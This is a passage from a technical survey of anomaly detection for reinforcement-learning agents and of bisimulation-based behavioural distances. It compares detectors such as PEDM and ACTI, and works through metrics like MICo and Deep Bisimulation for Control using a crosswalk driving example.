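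Aljaafari and colleagues find it puzzling that DEEDEE detects correlation over time although neither statistic measures it. Simple arithmetic can explain this, at least for the average. Ten independent noise values with a standard deviation of 1 largely cancel out, so their average has a standard deviation of only 0.32. If the noise has the same standard deviation but is correlated with φ = 0.95, neighbouring values tend to deviate in the same direction. The standard deviation of the average then rises to about 0.92, so the average typically strays nearly three times as far from its usual value.

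### Comparing scores at matched times

Some of these results look odd. On the cart, DEXTER's AUROC was 0.72 to 0.76 for the minor disturbances but only 0.55 to 0.71 for the severe ones, which should be easier to detect. On the reaching task, DEEDEE scored the same for minor and severe disturbances in four out of five cases.

An observation by Haider and colleagues may explain this. On the cart and the pushing task, the robot moves into a stable position and then stays there. These first movements are a small part of the training data, so several detectors gave them higher anomaly scores than the later disturbances. Their AUROCs for minor disturbances on the cart were as low as 0.23. Nasvytis and colleagues count a detector as successful if anomalies score consistently higher or consistently lower than normal cases, so they would report 0.23 as 0.77. Part of DEXTER's success on minor disturbances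 could therefore come from distinguishing early steps from late ones.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (July 2026) removes this effect with matched-time scoring. Suppose a detector's score is 1 in the first half of every episode and 3 in the second half, with or without a fault, and the fault begins halfway through. Comparing the scores after the fault with those before it gives a perfect AUROC of 1.0. Matched-time scoring instead compares each score after the fault with the score at the same time step in a second episode, run with the same random seed but no fault. Both scores are then 3, so the AUROC is 0.5.

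The difference was large for the Lyapunov detector, one of its eight detectors, which measures how quickly similar stretches of a trajectory drift apart. Its AUROC, averaged over nine kinds of anomaly on the simulated lunar lander, fell from 0.901 to 0.539. It still reached 0.812 when the benchmark labelled the later part of fault-free episodes as anomalous. PEDM's average fell only from 0.935 to 0.874 and was the highest of the eight.

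At matched times, the results for four faults in the lander's engines or dynamics were as follows.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Average delay of its alarm (at most 334 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lander sometimes repeats an old engine command | Density of states | 0.919 | 45 |
| All movements are larger | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
| Movements gradually get larger | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |
| Movements are larger only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 (no alarm) |

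PEDM ranked anomalies well but raised its alarm very late or not at all. Its threshold is the highest score from the fault-free validation data, and many anomalous scores exceed their fault-free counterparts but stay below that maximum. A detector based on statistics of recent readings was nearly as accurate when all movements were larger (0.899) and raised its alarm after 27 steps on average. These figures come from one task and one trained policy, so the ranking of detectors could differ elsewhere.

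### Running the prediction backwards

The same group then tested a new detector, ACTI, on six tasks with ten separately trained policies each. Mittag and colleagues train one model to predict the next state from the current state and the action, and a second model that works backwards from the next state to the current one. Some normal transitions are hard to predict in either direction. Subtracting one model's log-likelihood from the other's was meant to cancel this shared difficulty, so that only anomalous transitions stood out. ACTI measures how far the difference lies from its normal value at that time step and averages this over the last 20 steps.

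ACTI had the highest average AUROC of 15 detectors at matched times, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM and 0.905 for DEXTER. But the backward model doesn't seem to be the reason. A control version with only the forward model had an AUROC 0.002 higher, which was not a statistically significant difference, and raised its alarms about two steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend the control over their original design.

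They traced the gains to simpler parts of the method. Averaging over 20 steps instead of using a single score added 0.040 to the AUROC, adjusting for the time step added 0.009, and giving the model the agent's action added 0.010. In a pilot with one policy and no matched times, the action had appeared to add 0.09, so the older scoring method would have exaggerated its value ninefold.

The 0.958 average also mostly reflects sensory anomalies. To compare tasks fairly, Mittag and colleagues averaged only over the four anomalies that they could apply at controlled strengths in all six tasks. Three of these corrupt the recorded observations without changing the dynamics, and the fourth is the stuck actuator. When the lunar lander's movements were enlarged, which is clearly a semantic change, ACTI scored 0.805 and PEDM 0.790, so ACTI's lead nearly disappeared.

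### A guarantee for transitions

An engineer can't choose a threshold from an AUROC alone, and PEDM's late alarms show how much that choice matters. Prashant and colleagues choose theirs by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to give a guarantee about future ones. Their detector has five autoencoders that reconstruct the next state, using the current state as extra information, and tend to reconstruct it poorly when the transition was rare in training.

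They collect the reconstruction errors from the training environment and sort them from smallest to largest. If there are 1,000 errors and the threshold is the 950th, a new normal transition will exceed it about 5 percent of the time. The engineer can therefore control the rate of false alarms by choosing the threshold. This works however the errors are distributed, as long as the new transition comes from the same source as the recorded ones. For an agent it is only approximate, because successive transitions in an episode depend on each other.

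Prashant and colleagues describe their guarantee differently, as a true positive rate of 1 − δ, where the engineer chooses δ. For this they place the threshold near the bottom of the sorted list, so with δ = 0.05 it is the 50th smallest of the 1,000 errors. The detector raises an alarm if none of the five autoencoders has an error below the threshold. But all the recorded errors come from the training environment, so they contain no information about how large the errors of anomalies will be. For a single autoencoder, the stated rate would hold if anomalies were at least as hard to reconstruct as normal transitions. That is plausible for a large change in gravity, but a frozen sensor that repeats its last reading might well be easier to reconstruct than one whose readings change.

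A single autoencoder with this threshold also flags about 95 percent of normal transitions. Requiring all five autoencoders to agree lowers this false alarm rate, as Prashant and colleagues intend, but it can also lower the detection rate that the guarantee is supposed to cover.

The detector itself did fairly well. On four tasks with altered physics or disturbed actions, its AUROC was between 0.733 and 0.814, compared with 0.648 to 0.799 for PEDM. In the unaltered training environments, it distinguished rarely visited states from familiar ones with an AUROC between 0.771 and 0.936. PEDM wasn't designed to make that distinction, and Prashant and colleagues didn't test it on that task.

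### Why simple statistics go so far

Nasvytis and colleagues added correlated noise to the states, which is a semantic anomaly by their definition. Two simple statistics detected it better than a model of the dynamics did. A density score was best at detecting the lander's stuck engine commands, although it is computed from the current state alone, without the action or what follows.

One explanation is that the benchmarks don't require a detector to respond to meaning. Most of their anomalies are noise, constant forces or constant factors that start at one moment and last until the end, and these shift ordinary averages. Ahmed and Courville objected similarly to tests that set one image dataset against another, because pixel statistics were enough to tell them apart. Aljaafari and colleagues ask whether DEEDEE mainly detects that noise has appeared, whatever its type. They call for harder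 benchmarks, including anomalies designed to deceive the detector.

The other explanation is that changes in meaning leave statistical traces. An agent keeps acting in the changed environment, so a fault soon takes it to places it didn't visit in training. When the lander repeats an old engine command, it drifts into unfamiliar positions and speeds, and the density score responds to those. Aljaafari and colleagues lean towards this explanation, suggesting that many kinds of anomaly affect an agent's trajectory through a few "low-order statistics". On this view, the score can detect a fault without identifying it, which may be enough for an engineer who only needs an alarm but not for one who has to choose a repair. *OOD-RL-Bench* warns against concluding that the density score had identified the actuator fault.

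Both explanations are probably right for some anomalies, because the traces don't always appear. On the cart, where the policy compensated for severe disturbances and so stayed in familiar states, the detectors other than PEDM scored between 0.39 and 0.65. Mittag and colleagues enlarged the movements of the lunar lander and of Acrobot, a swinging two-part pendulum, and compared scores at matched times. Mahalanobis distance and density, computed on single states, reached only 0.54 to 0.60. ACTI, which uses whole transitions, reached 0.81 on the lander and 0.96 on Acrobot. At least in these cases, a detector needs information about how one state leads to the next.

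The traces can also cause false alarms, because averages shift for harmless reasons, such as dusk or a longer stretch of motorway, and DEEDEE has no information about which shifts affect the task.

Weakened brakes, one of Müller and colleagues' examples, would be a more demanding test. The car's speed, position and camera images stay normal until it brakes, because only the effect of braking has changed. The closest equivalent in *OOD-RL-Bench* is the lander fault that changes the craft's movements only when the main engine fires, and it was the hardest of the four lander faults to detect. Mittag and colleagues later tried similar faults on two other tasks. ACTI reached an AUROC of about 0.90 on a simplified version of the video game Breakout, but no detector exceeded 0.65 on Acrobot.

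## Bisimulation metrics: similarity by reward and consequence

A detector based on the dynamics does not give a distance between two states, and it can react to changes that do not reduce the agent's reward. Behavioural distances address both problems by comparing states by the immediate and future rewards that follow from them. The best known is the bisimulation metric, and most of the others are variations on it.

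### Exact bisimulation

Bisimulation began in theoretical computer science as a test of whether two processes behave the same way. Robert Givan, Thomas Dean and Matthew Greig adapted it to MDPs in 2003. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they have the same reward and the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states.

The definition refers to itself, but a computer can still apply it. It starts with all states in one group and splits a group whenever two members differ in reward or in their chances of reaching some group. When no group needs splitting, the states still together are bisimilar. They have the same optimal value (the value under the best policy), so an agent loses nothing by treating them as one state.

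The bisimulation test is too strict for most practical purposes, as Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012) explain in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004. In their example, only one state yields a reward, and two other states can lead to it. If one does so with probability 0.500 and the other with probability 0.501, they are not bisimilar, however small the reward. Transition probabilities usually come from measurements, which almost never agree exactly. The test also gives the same answer whether the second probability is 0.501 or 0.9, because it only determines whether the states are bisimilar, not how much they differ.

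### From a test to a distance

Ferns and colleagues replaced the test with a distance that grows gradually as rewards and probabilities diverge. In the form now common, it is

d(s, t) = max over actions a of [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ · W(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)) ]

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. The second is the discount factor times the Wasserstein distance W between the two distributions of next states. The original version scales rewards to between 0 and 1 and weights each term, which changes the units.

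The Wasserstein distance W measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution over next states into another. Each amount moved is multiplied by the distance d between the state it leaves and the state it reaches, and W is the smallest possible total. Suppose that after braking, the road is empty with probability 0.9 in one case and 0.7 in the other, and otherwise the pedestrian is still there. Turning the first distribution into the second requires moving 0.2 of the probability from "empty" to "pedestrian". If those two states are 11 apart, W is 0.2 × 11 = 2.2. When transitions are deterministic, W is just the distance between the two next states, as Castro (2019) points out in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*.

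The distance d appears on both sides of the formula because W depends on it. To compute d, one can set all distances to zero and apply the formula repeatedly. If two tables of distances differ by at most 1 for any pair of states, they differ by at most γ after one update, because the reward terms are identical and the discount shrinks the rest. Every starting table therefore converges to the same table, the fixed point, which further updates leave unchanged. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) shows that, starting from zero, the error after n updates is at most γⁿ times the largest reward difference, divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9 and a largest difference of 11, 89 updates bring every distance to within 0.01 of its final value.

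Ferns and colleagues also proved that the distance limits how much two states can differ in optimal value V*. In the unweighted form, the theorem is

|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t)

The proof uses similar updates, also starting from zero, to compute the optimal values, and shows that each update preserves the bound. For any one action, the values of s and t differ by at most the reward difference plus γ times the difference in expected next value. If the bound holds before an update, moving some probability from one next state to another changes the expected value by at most the probability moved times the distance between those two states. The bound therefore also holds after the update.

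This guarantee lets an engineer simplify a large MDP. If they merge all states within a distance ε of a chosen state, the optimal values change by at most 2ε / (1 − γ), or 20ε when γ is 0.9.

### The crosswalk as a worked example

The crosswalk becomes a small MDP if we assign rewards to two actions. The discount factor is 0.9.

| State | Drive on | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on the crosswalk | −10, and the drive ends | 0, and the road is then empty |
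| Empty road | +1, and the drive ends | 0, and the road stays empty |

Driving on earns −10 in the pedestrian state and 1 on the empty road, a difference of |−10 − 1| = 11. The drive then ends in both cases, so there are no later differences to add. Braking earns 0 in both states and leads to the same empty road, so its difference is 0. The distance between the two states is the larger of these differences, 11.

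The occupied crosswalk has the same rewards at noon and at dusk, and braking leads to empty roads that differ only in the light, so the bisimulation distance between the two states is 0. The bisimulation metric correctly ranks the two changes that L2 distance ranked in the wrong order, without anyone having to specify that the light is irrelevant.

The distance between the deer and the pedestrian depends on the penalty for hitting the deer. If that penalty is 10, the same as for the pedestrian, the distance is 0. If it is 4, the distance is 6.

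The optimal value is 1 on the empty road and 0.9 with the pedestrian, where a good driver brakes and earns the same reward one step later. The values differ by 0.1, well within the bound of 11. The theorem guarantees similar values when the distance is small, but values can also be similar when the distance is large, as they are here.

*Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a simpler distance, the largest difference between the two states' optimal values for the same action. Driving on has a value of −10 with the pedestrian and 1 without, and braking has a value of 0.9 in both, so the distance is again 11. But it can be 0 for two states whose rewards arrive at different times, if those rewards add up to the same value.

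### Distance under a particular policy

The distance of 11 comes entirely from driving into the pedestrian, which no competent driver would do. Castro calls the metric pessimistic because it includes even the worst actions, and *BATS* (2022) similarly objects that a competent agent won't take an obviously bad action. Castro's alternative compares only what happens under a given policy π:

d_π(s, t) = |R_π(s) − R_π(t)| + γ · W(P_π(s), P_π(t))

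Here R_π(s) is the expected reward when π chooses the action, and P_π(s) is the resulting distribution of next states. This distance bounds the difference in value under π rather than the difference in optimal value.

The best policy brakes for the pedestrian and drives on when the road is empty, so the immediate rewards are 0 and 1. The next states are the empty road and the end of the drive, which are 1 apart because the car can still earn a reward of 1 on the empty road. The distance between the pedestrian state and the empty-road state is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Under a policy that always brakes, the car earns nothing from either state, so the distance between them is 0.

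| Pair of states | Ferns metric | Best policy | Always brake | Always drive on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, empty road | 11 | 1.9 | 0 | 11 |
| Pedestrian at noon, at dusk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian, deer that costs 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Comparing whole futures also gives 1.9. Under the best policy, the rewards are 0, 1, 0, 0 and so on from the pedestrian, and 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on from the empty road. They differ by 1 at each of the first two steps, and the second difference is discounted to 0.9. Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2024) prove in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* that this works in general for a fixed policy. If the futures are random, the metric pairs them step by step in the way that minimizes the expected discounted difference in rewards. The values differ by only 0.1 because the later reward largely makes up for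 the missing earlier one, whereas the metric does not let differences cancel.

The pessimism can be useful in a detector, because one reason to have a detector is that the policy may be wrong. The distance of 11 reflects how bad it would be to mistake an occupied crosswalk for an empty one, while the distance of 1.9 is calculated on the assumption that the car makes no mistake. Castro also accepts that pessimism is desirable for guaranteeing safe behaviour.

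Comparing the two distances could expose faults in a policy. Suppose a car brakes for pedestrians at noon but drives into them at dusk. The Ferns distance between an occupied crosswalk at noon and one at dusk is 0, because the car ought to act the same way in both. Castro's distance is 10.9. The values of the two states under this policy are 0.9 and −10, so they also differ by 10.9.

Castro also objects that the Ferns metric matches actions by name. In his example, two states have the same optimal value, but the best action is "a" in one and "b" in the other, and the distance between them is as large as that value. A road and its mirror image would have the same problem, because steering left in one corresponds to steering right in the other. An earlier variant, lax bisimulation, solves this by matching each action with the most similar action in the other state, but it is still pessimistic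 because it also counts bad actions.

### MICo: comparing sampled next states

The Ferns metric is slow to compute because it requires finding an optimal transport plan for every pair of states. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021) estimate in *MICo* that the computation time grows in practice with roughly the fifth power of the number of states, so twice as many states take about 32 times as long. The metric is also hard to estimate from experience, because an agent sees only one next state each time it acts rather than the whole distribution, and estimates based on such samples are generally biased.

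MICo stands for "matching under independent couplings". It follows a given policy, as Castro's distance does, but replaces the cheapest plan with an average over independent draws:

U(s, t) = |R_π(s) − R_π(t)| + γ · average of U(s′, t′)

The next states s′ and t′ come from separate random draws. An agent can estimate this average from pairs of recorded transitions, much as it learns values. The distance still bounds the difference in value under the policy.

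The disadvantage is that a state can have a non-zero distance to itself. *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation* (Bertran, Talbott and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two states that each lead, with equal probability, to one of the same two dissimilar states. Their next-state distributions are identical, so the Wasserstein distance between them is 0. But two independent draws differ half the time, so the average distance between draws is half the distance between the dissimilar states.

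Because MICo can give a state a nonzero distance to itself, a different state can be nearer. In the crosswalk example, suppose that whenever the car brakes, the pedestrian stays for another step with probability one half. Under the best policy, the occupied crosswalk has a MICo distance of about 1.06 to itself, because the pedestrian may leave at different times in two runs. Its distance to the end of the drive is 0.82. A detector that looks up the nearest recorded state would therefore match an occupied crosswalk to a finished drive, even if an identical occupied crosswalk was on record.

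Castro and colleagues correct for this by subtracting half of each state's self-distance. The occupied crosswalk is then at distance 0 from itself and 0.29 from the end of the drive. But the crosswalk's value is 0.82 and a finished drive's is 0, so the corrected distance no longer bounds the difference in value. On randomly generated MDPs, the corrected distance did exceed that difference on average. Bertran and colleagues instead use the same random numbers for both draws, so that two runs from the same state stay identical.

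The self-distance can measure how unpredictable an agent is. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model agents, replacing the reward difference with a judgement of whether two actions agree: 0 if each implies the other, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. The distance of a conversation to itself is then the expected disagreement, discounted over time, between two runs that continue from it. Training agents to keep this distance low made their results vary less between runs in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. This training needs no reward, but an agent with a low self-distance can still be consistently wrong.

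### Comparing best actions instead of rewards

Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that reward differences can be both too strict and too permissive. A taxi should drive the same way whether the fare is 5 or 50, but a distance based on rewards separates the two trips. Conversely, two states may earn the same rewards although they call for different actions. Their policy similarity metric therefore compares the best policy's choices:

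d*(s, t) = difference between π*(s) and π*(t) + γ · W(next states under π*)

The first term is 0 if the best policy π* chooses the same actions with the same probabilities in both states, and 1 if it never chooses the same action in both. The pedestrian and the deer are at distance 0 whether the penalty for hitting the deer is 10 or 4, because the car should brake for both. The pedestrian and the empty road are at least 1 apart.

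Agarwal and colleagues consider an agent that copies the best action from the most similar familiar state. They prove that its total discounted disagreement with the best policy is at most (1 + γ) / (1 − γ) times the largest such distance between a state and the familiar state it copies from, or 19 times that distance for γ = 0.9. No such bound holds for Castro's distance.

One test of the policy similarity metric used a game in which a block has to jump over an obstacle at the right moment, with 18 variants for training and 268 unseen ones for testing. When the training variants were widely spread, an agent trained on randomly altered images solved 50.7 percent of the unseen variants. Adding the metric raised this to 87.0 percent, while adding Castro's distance lowered it to 41.4 percent. In this game, Castro's distance is 0 between moments that are equally far from the start, even if the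 obstacle is close in one and far away in the other.

The two versions also differed in how the network learned the distances. When Agarwal and colleagues swapped the learning procedures, the policy similarity metric fell to 17.5 percent and Castro's distance to 23.1 percent. The choice of metric therefore explains only part of the improvement.

In another version of the game, the agent had to jump over red obstacles but hit green ones. Randomly altering the colours made the agent perform worse, because it learned to ignore colour. The policy similarity metric separates red obstacles from green ones because the best actions differ, so nobody had to specify that colour mattered in this version.

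This metric's main weakness for a detector is that it doesn't reflect how serious a mistake would be. For example, choosing the wrong lane and running someone over can count as equally large disagreements.

### The same state in two environments

The previous definitions of a semantic anomaly counted any change in the dynamics, whether it was ice or 1 percent more gravity. A version of the Ferns metric that compares states from two different MDPs can measure how much such a change matters. It uses the same formula as the original, but takes the rewards and next states of s from one MDP and those of t from the other. Tao and colleagues prove that this version keeps the bound on optimal values.

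Suppose that on ice, braking for the pedestrian fails one time in five, and the car then hits them. The expected reward for braking is −2 instead of 0, and the drive ends in a fifth of cases instead of always continuing on an empty road. The distance between the occupied crosswalk on a dry road and the same crosswalk on ice is therefore 2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 2.18. If braking fails once in a thousand times, the distance is about 0.01. An engineer could set a threshold between these two distances.

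The metric also covers changes to the reward, which the definitions based on dynamics leave out. If a new law turns a reward of +1 for driving past a waiting person into a penalty of 2, the distance between the old and new versions of that state is 3. But calculating the metric requires knowing both environments, whereas a detector such as PEDM needs only data from the normal one.

### Whatever the reward leaves out

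All the reward-based versions give "task-relevant" an exact meaning, which is their strength. The ugly duckling theorem doesn't specify how to weight the properties of two things, and in these metrics the rewards and the discount factor set the weights. For example, a billboard that plays videos changes thousands of pixels unpredictably, but two states that differ only in the video are at distance 0 because no reward depends on it.

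Because a bisimulation metric follows the reward exactly, it also reproduces any mistakes in it. Suppose an engineer rewards progress but forgets to penalise collisions, so driving on earns +1 whether or not a pedestrian is in the way. The states with and without the pedestrian are then at distance 0. This is correct for the reward as written, but a detector built on the metric would miss the pedestrian.

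Rare rewards cause a similar problem. Liu, Zang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images*, note that if the reward is always zero, all states are at distance 0 from one another. An agent that hasn't yet found any reward likewise has no basis for telling states apart. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list this among the main limitations of such metrics because rewards in real-world settings are often sparse.

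The metric also merges states that people distinguish. If hitting a deer carries the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian, the metric treats the two as identical, even though anyone writing an accident report has to distinguish them. The engineer can add a reward for correct reports, or compute the metric with a different reward from the one that trains the agent, but these fixes only work for distinctions the engineer has thought of. A detector is meant in large part to catch distinctions the engineer did not foresee.

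### States the agent has never met

Even with a perfect reward, detectors face a harder problem because the metric requires knowledge of consequences in exactly the states where the agent lacks it. To compute the distance between the first pedestrian and the empty road, the agent must know that driving on would earn −10, but if it never met a pedestrian in training, it has no experience of that reward. If it assumes that driving on earns +1 as usual, it again computes a distance of 0.

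Errors in a model of the dynamics can also cause larger errors in the metric. For the policy-dependent metric, Liu and colleagues bound the error in a distance by 2 / (1 − γ) times the model's largest error, measured as a Wasserstein distance. With γ = 0.9 the factor is 20, so a model error of 0.1 could shift a distance by up to 2, more than the 1.9 between the pedestrian and the empty road under the best policy. This is a worst case, and typical errors may be much smaller.

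Sampling removes the need for a complete model, at least for a fixed policy. In *Distances for Markov chains from sample streams*, Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2025) estimate bisimulation metrics from recorded transitions and prove how many samples are enough. But the samples must still include the states being compared. In a simulator, an engineer can place a pedestrian on the road and let the car drive on, but this would be too dangerous on a real street.

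All these distances compare states, but a car receives only camera frames. Researchers therefore train neural networks to estimate the metric from images. Such a network can separate two states only if their frames differ.

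## Learning behavioural distances from images

There are far too many possible camera frames to store the distance between every pair in a table. Researchers therefore train an encoder to turn each frame into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, so that the distance between two embeddings matches the behavioural distance between the situations the frames show.

### Deep Bisimulation for Control

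An early method of this kind, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), comes from Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*. The encoder trains while the agent is still learning to act, and the program repeats these steps:

1. The agent encodes the current frame, chooses an action from the embedding, and stores the frame, the action, the reward and the next frame.
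2. The program draws a batch of stored steps and shuffles a copy of it, so that each step i gets a random partner j.
3. A dynamics model predicts the next embedding for both steps, each time as a bell curve with a mean and a spread.
4. The program computes a target distance, which is the difference between the two rewards plus γ times the Wasserstein distance between the two predictions.
5. It adjusts the encoder so that the distance between the two current embeddings moves closer to the target. It also updates the policy and the dynamics model.

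The loss for one pair is

loss = ( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ · W₂(Pᵢ, Pⱼ) )²

Here zᵢ and zⱼ are the embeddings, ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between their corresponding numbers, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the predicted bell curves. The program holds the target fixed during the update, so only the current embeddings change. The rewards come from actions the agent took, so DBC approximates the policy-dependent metric. The implementation also contains a model that predicts the reward, according to *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021).

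Suppose frame i shows the occupied crosswalk, where the car brakes and earns 0, and frame j shows the empty road, where it drives on and earns 1. Frame i leads to an empty road, and frame j leads to the end of the drive. If the encoder currently places these two next states 0.5 apart, the target distance between frames i and j is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45. If it places frames i and j only 0.2 apart, the loss is 1.25² ≈ 1.56, and the update pushes them apart. As later updates move the next states towards their true distance of 1, the target rises to 1.9, the exact distance between frames i and j under the best policy.

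Two images of the same road, one at noon and one at dusk, have equal rewards, and their next frames also differ only in the light. The target is then 0.9 times the current distance, so each round of fitting shrinks that distance by a tenth. After 44 rounds, less than 1 percent of it is left, and the encoder's output barely depends on the light.

### Video backgrounds and a simulated highway

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues tested DBC on the DeepMind Control suite, a set of simulated robots that the agent controls from camera images. They replaced the plain background first with drifting coloured circles and then with ordinary videos. On plain backgrounds, an agent that learns by reconstructing its frames generally did best. DBC performed about as well with circles as without them, and with videos it did substantially better than the other methods. An agent trained only with circles could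 also cope with videos.

They also built a highway in the driving simulator CARLA, with 20 other vehicles and five cameras on the car's roof. They compared DBC with soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard algorithm that DBC builds on, and with DeepMDP, which trains an encoder to predict rewards and next embeddings but has no distance loss.

| Average over 100 drives | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
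| Drives counted as successes | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| Distance driven | 123 m | 107 m | 179 m |
| Crash intensity | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |

DBC drove the farthest, although DeepMDP crashed less severely. On a map of DBC's embeddings, some frames with an obstacle on the right lay close together, whether the obstacle was a dark wall, a bright car or a truck.

Any flaw in the reward also carries over to the learned distance. In this test, the car earns one point per metre of progress and loses one point per 10,000 newton-seconds of collision impulse. A car that hits a 70-kilogram pedestrian at 36 kilometres an hour transfers roughly 700 newton-seconds, so it would lose about 0.07 points, the reward for 7 centimetres of progress. The simulated highway had no pedestrians, but with this reward, even a perfectly trained encoder could represent an occupied crosswalk and an empty one as nearly identical.

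### Embeddings that explode or collapse

The target distance depends on the encoder's own output, so errors can compound. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) describes two ways this ruins the embeddings.

The embeddings can grow without limit when the dynamics model predicts next embeddings that are too far apart. If γ = 0.9 and the predictions are 20 percent farther apart than the current embeddings, the target distance between two frames with equal rewards is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times their current distance, so the distance doubles about every nine rounds. A true bisimulation distance can't exceed the range of the rewards divided by 1 − γ, which is 10 for rewards between 0 and 1. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong therefore cap the length of every embedding, real or predicted, at half this limit, so that no two embeddings can be farther apart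 than the limit.

The embeddings can also shrink towards a single point, typically when rewards are sparse. If the current policy has not yet reached any reward, every pair of frames is like the noon and dusk pair, and each round shrinks the distances by a tenth. For deterministic transitions, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove that the average distance between states equals the average reward difference divided by 1 − γ. The collapse can perpetuate itself, because an agent with nearly identical embeddings can hardly learn the behaviour that would lead it to a reward. The Ferns metric is less vulnerable, since it also counts actions that the current policy doesn't take.

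They propose two remedies for the collapse. The first gives the agent a bonus whenever its dynamics model predicts badly, which creates differences in reward and encourages exploration. The second requires the encoder to keep enough information to infer the agent's last action from two successive embeddings.

In one test, an agent balancing a pole earned a reward only when the pole's angle was within 1 percent of the usual range. DBC's embeddings exploded, and the cap alone fixed this. When random numbers were added to the state as a distraction, SAC failed too, but an agent with the cap and the bonus still solved the task. On Mountain Car, where a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill, every method without the bonus stayed close to zero reward.

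Neither remedy does much to make the encoder keep information about a pedestrian in the embedding. As with TaskSense, the embedding can reveal the action without that information, and the bonus shrinks as the agent gets better at predicting its surroundings.

### Doing without bell curves

DBC predicts Gaussian distributions because the 2-Wasserstein distance (W₂) between two Gaussians has a simple formula. If the features vary independently, W₂² is the sum, over all features, of the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

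A bell curve can describe the future badly. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb is equally likely to stay there or step out, and the embeddings of these outcomes are 0 and 10. The best-fitting bell curve has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. A situation whose outcomes actually follow that curve gets the same fit, so the formula gives a distance of 0 between two quite different futures.

The formula also uses straight-line distance, whereas DBC compares the current embeddings by adding up absolute differences. Two embeddings that differ by 1 in each of 50 features are 7.1 apart in straight-line distance but 50 apart when the differences are added up. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong point out that the earlier proofs of a unique solution don't cover this mix of distances.

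MICo doesn't need to model next states as Gaussian distributions because it compares recorded next states. Castro and colleagues added it as an extra training objective to a range of agents that play Atari games, and to SAC and DBC on the DeepMind Control suite. This clearly improved performance on both sets of tasks.

However, MICo can give a state a non-zero distance to itself. Zang, Li and Wang (2022), in *SimSR*, avoid this by keeping MICo's update rule but measuring the angle between embeddings:

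distance = 1 − (zᵢ · zⱼ) / (|zᵢ| |zⱼ|)

This cosine distance is 0 for embeddings that point in the same direction, 1 for embeddings at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. The length of an embedding no longer affects the distance, so the embeddings can't explode. But behavioural distances can be as large as 10 in the example above, and the cosine distance, which is at most 2, can't match them unless the engineer scales the rewards down. Using the angle also doesn't prevent a collapse when there are no rewards, because the target still shrinks in every round.

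SimSR beat DBC, MICo and DeepMDP on each of five control tasks with plain backgrounds and three with video backgrounds. Without the scaling to equal length, the agent did not reach acceptable performance.

### Revising the reward term

In 2025 and 2026, two papers changed how the target compares rewards. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) begins with a weakness of the policy-dependent metric. In its example, the policy chooses at random in each of two states between an action that earns 0 and one that earns 1. The average reward is 0.5 in both, so the metric places them at distance 0, even though the policy uses different actions in the two states.

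The new distance uses the average difference between individual rewards instead of the difference between the average rewards. In the example, two randomly drawn rewards differ by 1 half the time, so the reward term rises from 0 to 0.5. But two rewards drawn from the same state differ just as often, so part of the new distance, as with MICo, reflects randomness within a state rather than a difference between states.

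Their second change lets training adjust the weight of the reward difference relative to the difference between the next states. They added the original and revised versions of MICo and SimSR to DrQ-v2, an agent that learns from randomly shifted images. The table gives scores out of 1,000 on three of the nine tasks. Scores for the versions with a metric are averages over three training runs.

| Task | DrQ-v2 alone | With MICo | With revised MICo | With SimSR | With revised SimSR |
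|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher Hard | 572 | 307 | 963 | 95 | 857 |
| Cheetah Run | 691 | 483 | 791 | 767 | 848 |
| Quadruped Walk | 680 | 249 | 652 | 575 | 786 |

The original metrics made the agent worse on seven of the nine tasks, while the revised MICo improved it on eight and the revised SimSR on all nine. TACO, a method that learns to match states and actions with the states that follow, still outscored the revised MICo on six tasks and the revised SimSR on seven. All of these tests used plain backgrounds, so they show that the revision helps agents learn but do not test whether it helps them ignore distractions.

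*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses sparse rewards. Its method, TEB, predicts a bell curve for the reward in each situation. To compare the rewards in two situations, it draws a random sample from each curve instead of using the recorded rewards. The spread of each curve can't fall below a fixed minimum, so the samples almost always differ and the target distance never shrinks to zero.

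This minimum distance is uninformative by itself. Two samples from the same normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 differ by about 0.11 on average, whether the situations being compared are noon and dusk or an occupied and an empty crosswalk. The predicted means are more informative. The predictor is trained on the sum of the next several rewards, so a reward a few steps away can already distinguish two situations.

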